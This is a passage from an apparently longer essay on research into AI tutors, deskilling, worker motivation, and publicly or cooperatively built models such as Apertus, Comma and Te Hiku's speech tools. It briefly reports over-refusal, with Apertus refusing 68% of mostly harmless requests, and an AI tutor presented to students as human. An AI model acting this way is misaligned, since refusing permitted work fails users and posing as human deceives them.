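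*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most worrying result. At the University of Maryland, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to offer their classes a study assistant that the university had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those offered the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

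Few students used this tool either. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and 40% of those did so for a single session. If it affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. A drop that large would move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, which isn't believable for a chatbot that many of them opened only once.

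Something other than use must explain most of the gap. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few harsh graders could explain much of it. The offer of an official assistant may also have changed how instructors taught, or made students feel freer to use ChatGPT. The trial also barely tested tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutor mode, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. The university is still holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

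| Trial | What teachers did with the tool | How much students used it | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Planned and led every lesson that used it | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, two school years | Supervised practice sessions in which it was optional | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
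| Maryland, one term | Could choose its course materials and its mode | About 15% opened it at least once | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

The best result came from the trial where the lesson made it hard to avoid the tutor. That fits *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026), a study of Khan Academy in India where schools protected and supervised weekly practice time. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. But the three trials in the table differ in country, age and subject, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of teaching.

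Liu also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor that schools in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. This comparison is no substitute for a trial, because the students who used it more may simply have been more motivated, as Barshay (2026) warns in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

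Neither accuracy nor ownership explains the pattern well. Google, one of the world's largest companies, got the best result, while Khan Academy is a non-profit and the University of Maryland is public. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university trials, found no significant difference in learning between students who used GPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable GPT-4. Perhaps most coursework was easy enough for both models.

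### Hints that students would rather skip

Adding restrictions to an AI tutor does not always protect learning better. In an experiment with 334 German university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some students an AI tutor from the start and made others read the textbook on their own first. The tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to wait. The students were paid for good exam results, so they had a reason to want explanations while preparing. The Turkish students had a reason to want answers because their practice scores counted towards their grades.

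Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, varied the design more directly. They randomly gave more than 6,000 middle-school students practice software with or without an AI tutor, and required some of them to master each kind of problem before moving on. After a mistake, students with the AI were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a later test, the best evidence of a gain came from students who had both the AI and the mastery rule, but it was only marginally significant. The AI therefore seems to have helped students correct mistakes during practice more than it helped them remember how to solve the problems later.

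A tutor that holds back answers also has to keep students interested. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a change to the instructions of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, that made it give away the final answer 85.5% less often. Students' cognitive engagement then fell, apparently because more of them passively kept trying to get the answer out of it.

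During the Turkish trial, a teacher and another member of staff stayed in the room to make sure that nobody opened a different website. GPT Tutor therefore protected learning where students couldn't get the finished solution with one click. A tutor's design can make working through a problem more attractive, but students at home, who can open ChatGPT in another tab, still have to choose to do it. Schools can deal with this through supervision and exams. Few workplaces have anyone whose job is to stop adults from using AI to finish faster.

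### Doctors and programmers

The best-known study of lost skill at work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. The AI, which isn't generative, marks suspicious spots on the video, while the doctor still steers the instrument and makes every decision.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

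If AI caused the drop, the study counts against the design reply, because the system already leaves the central task to the doctor. But the study is observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With AI, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, that figure suggests the later patients were healthier or the working conditions worse.

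In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a smaller scale. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, this group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was biggest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with AI also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, though that difference could be chance.

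Accuracy can't have been the problem here, since the assistant could do the whole task correctly. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes, which is presumably how they learned to find faults. This supports the guess in the opening table that better models strengthen the objection about lost skill. But the evidence is only one quiz, taken right after a task of about half an hour, and a programmer who uses Trio every day may pick up the rest.

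Some people learned a good deal with the assistant. Programmers who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%. They all had the same tool but used it differently. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, however, and some of the groups contained only two or three people. A more curious programmer would probably both ask more questions and score higher. To test whether the assistant's design makes a difference, researchers would have to give some programmers an assistant that explains and others one that writes the code, as Bastani's team did with students.

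Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, explain why such a design might work. They argue that people build an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that studying finished products is no substitute. An assistant for learners should therefore leave the attempting and revising to them. But employers buy assistants to save the time this takes. A firm that expects a programmer to leave within two years has little reason to pay for slower work now so that another firm can employ a better programmer later.

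### Whether people still want to do the work

People can keep a skill but lose the motivation to use it. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants. Participants did a task such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, either alone or with AI, and then did a different task alone. Those who used AI produced better work on the first task but not on the second. When they switched to working alone, their interest in the work fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

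The drop came when participants no longer had the AI, so unaided work may feel dull by comparison. It isn't evidence that working with AI is dull. Someone who always had the AI would never feel the contrast. Participants also felt more in control once they were working alone. They were doing brief tasks that a researcher had chosen, so their results tell us little about Ines, who had picked her trade and spent years at it.

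AI can also lower the motivation of students who don't use it themselves. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomised trial in which teachers used AI and their students found the classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. By contrast, CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* reports that students in a University of Massachusetts Amherst economics class that used AI under set guidance were happier and more engaged than students in a second class that could not use it, though their scores were no different. With only two classes, the result could be due to one having livelier students. Teachers in Sierra Leone told Google's team that students rushed to the lessons with Gemini, but the eight-week trial was too short for the novelty of tablets to wear off.

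The claim that design can protect motivation is plausible but largely untested. None of these studies gave similar groups of people different versions of one AI and compared how much they wanted to carry on. Bastani's trial made that kind of comparison only for skill.

### Whether a say over the tools improves the job

Shop stewards at Lucas and the typographers of the UTOPIA project wanted well-designed tools and a part in designing them. If taking part in design makes jobs better, the objection about dehumanised work is partly about who decides how tools are designed, and a company could answer it by involving workers, without changing owners.

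Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke surveyed 5,334 finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries for the OECD report *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023). Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. But employers who consult their staff are probably better to work for in other ways too, which may partly explain the difference.

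Stronger evidence, though not about AI, comes from a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared these firms with smaller ones before and after the change. They found at most small improvements in job security, health, wages and how people rated their jobs. Interviews suggested that the representatives mostly helped information flow and had little power to stop anything. A place on a board may not be worth much to someone in Ines's position if the other members can outvote her.

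The effects may be larger when workers shape the change. In the 1940s Lester Coch and John French let groups of workers at a pyjama factory in Virginia help plan changes to their own jobs. These workers soon worked faster than before and none quit in the first forty days, while 3 of 18 quit in a group that management had only told about the changes. The groups were tiny, and the experiment measured output and departures, which matter to managers, but not whether the sewing had become more interesting.

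*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested courses in which instructors designed their own ways of using AI. Their students did 0.32 standard deviations better (margin of error 0.06 to 0.59) on assessments that AI couldn't help with, typically supervised exams on paper. Maryland's instructors, by contrast, had received a finished assistant and mostly left it on its default setting. The 2026 result is encouraging for people who think workers know best where a tool belongs. But the trial measured students' learning rather than instructors' feelings about their jobs, and it didn't compare the instructors' designs with equally careful ones by other people.

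Hollywood's writers won more direct control. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the studios agreed not to require members of the Writers Guild of America to use AI. A writer can therefore choose to write the first draft herself, which is close to what Ines is asking for, but the rule doesn't help writers whom the studios no longer hire.

### Keeping a skill that nobody needs

A tool that protected skill, grades and motivation would answer most of the objection that AI takes away work that develops the person doing it. It might not satisfy someone who thinks a person should do the work regardless of these effects.

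Tutoring is also skilled work, and two studies have tested AI tutors. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate applicants, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 students in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message before it was sent. Students helped by the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the AI tutor to the students as human.

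Critics who care about how much children learn have little to object to in these results, except perhaps the pretence. But other critics may think that a child who is stuck should have the attention of an adult who wants them to understand. For them, a better AI tutor makes things worse, because it strengthens the school's case for not hiring that adult.

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) looks for a reason to learn that would hold even if AI were perfect. Yao points out that if people need to learn only because AI makes mistakes, every improvement in AI weakens the case for learning. So Yao imagines a system that carries out any task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which tasks are worth doing. People would still have to set its goals, ask for reasons, challenge its decisions and sometimes refuse them. A student who hands in an essay but can't explain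 its main claim is losing the ability to do these things, however good the essay is.

This is a better argument for education than the fear of hallucinations, because greater accuracy wouldn't answer it. It is less useful to people who want to keep doing the work. Yao accepts that many tasks will disappear and that a student "need not write every sentence unaided" to learn how to order evidence. Ines could set the tone for a film, question the model's choices and reject a bad joke without writing a subtitle.

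Ines's cooperative could still help her stay in practice by having each member translate a scene a week. US aviation regulators have similarly urged pilots to fly by hand more often, so that they can take over when the autopilot fails. Ines would stay good at translating puns, and she might enjoy the exercise. But pilots practise because autopilots do fail. If the model never made a mistake, she would never need to take over from it, and no audience would see the scenes she translated for practice.

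## Models built by public bodies, cooperatives and communities

Ines's cooperative is imaginary, but several groups outside the large companies have built their own AI tools. Two Swiss universities have trained a large language model, a Māori broadcaster has made software that transcribes Māori speech, and a cooperative of archives and universities owns a program that reads old handwriting. Their experience lets us check the guesses in the opening table about what a new owner would change.

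### A public model from Switzerland

EPFL and ETH Zurich, both public universities, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download it and use it commercially. The team has also published the training data, the code and a charter of the principles it wants the model to follow, which few makers of open-weight models do.

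The researchers and their universities make the decisions about Apertus. Swiss taxpayers paid for most of the model but don't vote on it. A user who dislikes something in the charter can retrain the model if they have the engineers and computers to do so. Private companies take part too. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the team will get voluntary feedback from users of the Swiss firm Proton's AI assistant.

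EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing centre's contribution at more than 10 million hours of processor time. At an assumed commercial price of two or three dollars an hour, that comes to $20–30 million before salaries. The large AI companies spend far more, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the project uses a significant share of the public computing available and that its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges a debate about this. Xu and colleagues trained the larger model on half the text they had intended, to free the machines for the next version. Benanav's point about scarcity therefore applies to public models too, and in this case researchers rather than an elected board made the choice.

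People had downloaded Apertus about four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including the migration office's files on individuals. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in the newsroom to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* announces a free chat service that people can use without their own hardware.

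Ticino does gain control, because it can translate a migrant's papers without sending them to a commercial provider. Zurich's example is less encouraging. The digital agency Liip has tested Apertus in its assistant that answers residents' questions about the city, but the public version runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in an OpenAI family, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*.

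### Consent by opting out

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Xu and colleagues leave out sites that opt out, including copies made before the site did so. They use no paywalled sources and remove personal information from the text. During training, they also leave randomly chosen words out of those the model is trained to predict, which makes it harder for the model to memorise whole passages.

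This gives people more say than many companies have given them, but only a website's owner can opt out. If a fan site has posted Ines's subtitles, she has to rely on the site's owner to do it. The system also treats a site's silence as permission. For one large collection of web pages with pictures, the team excluded only the sites known to have refused, which removed about 2% of the material. It calculated that keeping only sites whose crawling rules it had on record would have discarded about 96%. Some other image collections didn't record which page a picture came from, so the team couldn't apply opt-outs to them.

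Apertus's training data also includes collections that Nvidia prepared, and its answers sometimes name another firm as its maker, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found nothing in their later training data to explain this, and they suspect the cause is text written by other firms' models. If they are right, a public model can be influenced by models whose makers were less careful about consent.

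### Permission without a change of owner

Comma is a stricter test of whether a model needs data used without consent. In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it. It includes old books, government documents, research papers and computer code. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models on it.

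The text is freely available, so a company could train a model on it and keep the model to itself. That would largely answer a complaint about copying without permission, but not one about concentrated power. Apertus, by contrast, is publicly owned but was trained on data whose authors mostly never gave permission.

Even in the Common Pile, most of the text is legal to reuse but was written by people who never specifically agreed to AI training. Somebody who put an essay under an open licence in 2012 agreed that others could reuse it if they gave credit, but could hardly have had chatbots in mind, and a chatbot usually gives no credit. Most public-domain books are by writers who have died and cannot be asked. The Common Pile team also warns that people sometimes upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

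Consent and ownership are separate questions, but some authors' consent to training depends on who will own the model. In *Histomat of F/OSS*, the free-software developer Hong Minhee wants AI developers to train on Hong's code but doesn't want the resulting models to become companies' exclusive property. A licence could set that condition, but it would help only if courts decided that training on the code requires a licence.

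### How far behind these models are

An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Version 1.5 is better, but how much better depends on the task.

In Xu and colleagues' own tests, the larger Apertus scores 70% at choosing and calling software tools, close to the 72% of Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size from 2024. On a test of finding and combining information in very long texts, it scores 66% at a length where Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, less than half its size, scores 95%. The team didn't design the larger Apertus to work as an agent. But the smaller Apertus follows instructions better than every model they compared it with.

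Its record on facts is poor. Out of 100 short factual questions, the larger model gets about 23 right and 60 wrong, and declines the other 17. That is a hallucination rate of about 78% by Artificial Analysis's definition, though it isn't directly comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% because the questions are different. The model now declines 88% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 62% for the first version, but it has also become too cautious. On a test made up largely of harmless requests that look harmful, it refuses 68%, though some of those deserve refusal. Public ownership hasn't made it easier to train a model to abstain when it should.

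Apertus does best at tasks that companies have the least commercial reason to work on, such as translating into Romansh, which has perhaps 60,000 speakers. Persönlich's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that bilingual judges gave Apertus's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, 77.1 points out of 100, up from 51.8 for the first version. Lia Rumantscha, the Romansh language organisation, attributes the gain to training material and research from its work with the University of Zurich.

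The gap comes from problems of money and engineering as well as from respecting consent. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that doing without some data does affect performance. But Xu and colleagues blame part of the larger model's weakness with pictures and sound on stopping its training early, and another part on a badly chosen setting.

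Kandpal and colleagues found that Comma, trained only on permitted text, performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of the same size, trained with similar amounts of computing. So at that scale, using only permitted text seems to lower quality only slightly. Those Llama models dated from 2023, however, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3, which was trained on many times as much text, did much better than Comma. Nobody has shown that permitted text alone is enough to train a model as good as today's best.

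### Speech, handwriting and song

Smaller groups have gone further on consent by making the training data themselves. Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori, partly to make decades of interviews with elderly native speakers more accessible. By 2024 Te Hiku reported that the software was 92% accurate.

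Te Hiku says it looks after the recordings for the community rather than owning them, and its licence follows the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It turned down an American company that offered to buy recordings. But it still relied on government money and Nvidia's chips, and refusing to sell its own recordings couldn't stop companies from training on Māori speech that was already online. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech model in 2022, the accompanying paper listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku's staff publicly asked what right OpenAI had to it.

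Transkribus, which turns images of handwritten pages into text, grew out of research funded by the European Union. Since 2019 it has belonged to READ-COOP, a European Cooperative Society based in Innsbruck whose members include archives, universities and individuals. This legal form normally gives each member one vote, however many shares they hold. Users can train the program on a new kind of handwriting by transcribing some pages themselves, and they choose whether to share the resulting model.

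The cooperative that runs Transkribus has to cover its costs, so it charges for pages beyond a free allowance. Some historians also dislike being unable to download the models they have trained and run them elsewhere, as they can with the open-source rival eScriptorium. Members have a vote, but many users aren't members, and for them Transkribus is much like any other paid online service.

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at London's Serpentine gallery in October 2024. They recorded 15 choirs around Britain singing from it and used the recordings to train AI models of choral singing. The plan was for the singers to own the recordings jointly through a data trust, and for a trustee to negotiate with anyone who wanted to use them. The trust was a gallery-backed experiment with far fewer contributors than even a small language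 model needs, but it is the clearest case in this section of people agreeing to a specific use before training began.

| Project | Who controls it | What trained it, and on what terms | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Public universities and a public computing centre | Mostly text from the web, unless the site opted out | Translation, research, searching documents |
| Comma | Researchers from non-profits, universities and companies | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Research |
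| Te Hiku's speech tools | A Māori broadcaster | Recordings that speakers volunteered | Transcribing Māori |
| Transkribus | A cooperative of archives, universities and individuals | Pages that people had transcribed | Reading old handwriting |
| Choral data trust | Singers, through a trustee | Songs that choirs recorded for the purpose | An exhibition |

Consent was easiest to get where the project was small and the contributors knew what it was for. A speech tool for one language needs a few hundred hours of recordings, whereas Apertus trained on trillions of words and word fragments. No developer could ask that many writers for permission, so a general model has to rely on text whose use nobody has objected to, as Apertus does, or on licences that people granted for other reasons, as Comma does.

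### An argument over a typo-checker

In February 2026, several writers who dislike the large AI companies disagreed about whether it matters who runs a model. In *Six Years of Pluralistic*, Cory Doctorow (2026), a novelist and critic of technology companies, wrote that he now checks each post on his blog for typos with Ollama, which he runs on his own laptop. It catches three or four mistakes a day, such as a doubled "the", but about half of what it flags isn't wrong.

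Doctorow expected some readers to object that such models are tainted by their origins, and called this "purity culture". He replied that William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist, and people still use computers. He thinks refusing to use the models reduces politics to careful shopping, and that people should take technology away from its owners and make free versions of it. He also thinks copying web pages to analyse them is no more unethical than running a search engine.

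The German critic who writes as tante replied the next day in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world* (2026). He asked, "What's the case for open source violence?" and argued that capable language models depend on disregarding the consent of the people whose work goes into them. If exploitation is part of how a model is made, making the model open doesn't remove it.

Hähnel's *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)* quotes Doctorow's critic agreeing that perfect purity leads nowhere, and complaining that Doctorow had invented an absolutist opponent to avoid specific criticisms. The critic also drafted a defence that he seems to have found reasonable, in which the user admits the problems, picks a small open-weight model and checks the results. Doctorow does nearly the same, except that he doesn't admit the problems.

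Hong's *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* drew on both tante and Doctorow. Hong agreed with tante that critics care about energy, consent and badly paid data labelling, not just Sam Altman's character, and that Doctorow had a double standard, since he refuses to join Bluesky on principle. But Hong objected that tante had treated reclaiming AI as if it required building a rival to GPT from scratch for billions of dollars. Hong's alternatives included licences, regulation that forced companies to release their models, and slower work on public models. Hong wanted to separate the tool from capital's use of it, as Marx did with machinery.

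Hong's first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation loses too much of an essay like tante's. Because tante's website seemed to feed nonsense to AI programs that tried to read it, Hong copied the text into a language model by hand. Although tante thinks chatbots cut readers off from authors, Hong needed one to read his essay at all.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and energy is the simplest example. In *Discernment*, a follow-up in July, Doctorow wrote that his typo-checker uses no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor. That probably understates it, but by too little to matter. A laptop that draws 50 watts for five minutes uses about four watt-hours, as much as an electric kettle uses in eight seconds. His critics could reply that training the model also took energy. Xu and colleagues estimate about 5 gigawatt-hours for the main training of the first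 Apertus and another 1.1 for extending it to version 1.5. Divided among four million downloads, that is about 1.5 kilowatt-hours each, roughly what a dishwasher uses in one or two loads.

So energy use is a weak objection to Doctorow's habit but a stronger one to training new models. A change of owner could raise or lower the total. Apertus was trained using hydropower, with lake water for cooling, but a company could do the same, and a public body with a coal-fired grid couldn't. If forty governments each trained a model like Apertus, they would use some 200 gigawatt-hours, and the fewer users a model has, the more training energy it takes per user. The Swiss estimate leaves out much of the testing and later training, and all the electricity consumed when people use the model.

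Whether capable models need to disregard consent is also partly a question of fact. If "capable" means good enough to spot a doubled word, Comma is probably a counterexample to tante's claim that they do, which would be easy to test, but there is no counterexample yet if it means as good as the best commercial models. Apertus is evidence for Hong's point about cost, since the Swiss used tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing rather than billions, though their model is weaker.

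Doctorow's setup isn't as free of companies as he suggests. Brennan Kenneth Brown pointed out in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* that Ollama is a venture-backed product built on another open-source program, llama.cpp, and that for over a year its releases left out the credit the licence required. Ollama runs models that others have trained, many of them from large companies, and Doctorow doesn't name the one he uses.

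Better figures wouldn't settle whether copying people's work without asking wrongs them. Doctorow compares it to compiling the Oxford English Dictionary, which also involved counting and sorting other people's words. Brown replies that a search engine sends readers to the original, whereas a model absorbs it. Doctorow's weakest comparison is with Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, because critics object to how companies obtained a model's contents, and a transistor isn't made from other people's writing. Buying stolen goods would be a closer comparison. Yet someone who downloads a free model pays the supposed thief nothing, so Doctorow can fairly ask whom he would help by refusing to use it.

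They also disagree about whether refusal is meant to change the industry or to avoid taking part in something wrong. A few bloggers' choices won't do much to change the industry, and Hähnel thinks all the participants overrate their influence, since most people use the big companies' models anyway. That hardly matters if the aim is to avoid taking part. Hong would rather ask whom a system serves and who gets shut out. This is a good question for a government deciding what to fund, but it is less helpful to a person deciding whether to download a model.

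### Tasks that few people were doing

Doctorow wouldn't let a model write his posts. He describes the blog as a labour of love and says the hard work "is a feature, not a bug", partly because it distracts him from chronic pain. He separates the work he values from the checking he doesn't, as Ines would. Some of his readers used to enjoy sending him his typos, and he says he feels bad about depriving them of that.

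Those readers still catch the mistakes that slip through, so the loss is tiny. The nature of the task also helps keep it small, as it does in most of the projects above. Nobody was going to transcribe all of Te Hiku's recordings by hand, and most old handwriting in Europe's archives would have stayed unread. Bajour's journalists would seldom have spent days searching parliamentary transcripts for one contradiction. The choirs' singing was the whole point of Herndon and Dryhurst's songbook, so the project gave them more singing to do, at least during the recording sessions.

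These projects are a biased sample for testing the objection that machines replace human activity, because communities and public funders tend to build what is missing, whereas a company looking for customers has a reason to automate work that somebody already pays for. We can infer little from the absence of complaints from Māori transcribers about how translators or illustrators would react to a cooperative that automated their trades. Software that reads old handwriting can also replace an activity people value, since some historians and volunteers love puzzling out a difficult page, and beginners learn to read old scripts by doing it.

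Ticino is the closest of these cases to Ines's. People translate official documents for a living, and the canton now uses a public model for some of that work. EPFL and Ibrahim describe the benefits for privacy and accuracy, but neither reports whether any translators lost work or now spend their days correcting the model's translations. Since 2023 a collective of French translators, En chair et en os ("In flesh and bone"), has campaigned for human translation of books, films and games. They seem unlikely to feel differently about a machine translation because two universities trained the model.

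They might feel differently about another language. Suppose the Swiss team used Apertus to subtitle Portuguese films in both English and Romansh. The owner, the training data and the electricity would be the same for both. Ines could lose her job because of the English subtitles, but the Romansh ones would take work from almost nobody, since hardly any Portuguese film has ever had them. A Romansh translator who had hoped to be paid to write them one day might still object.
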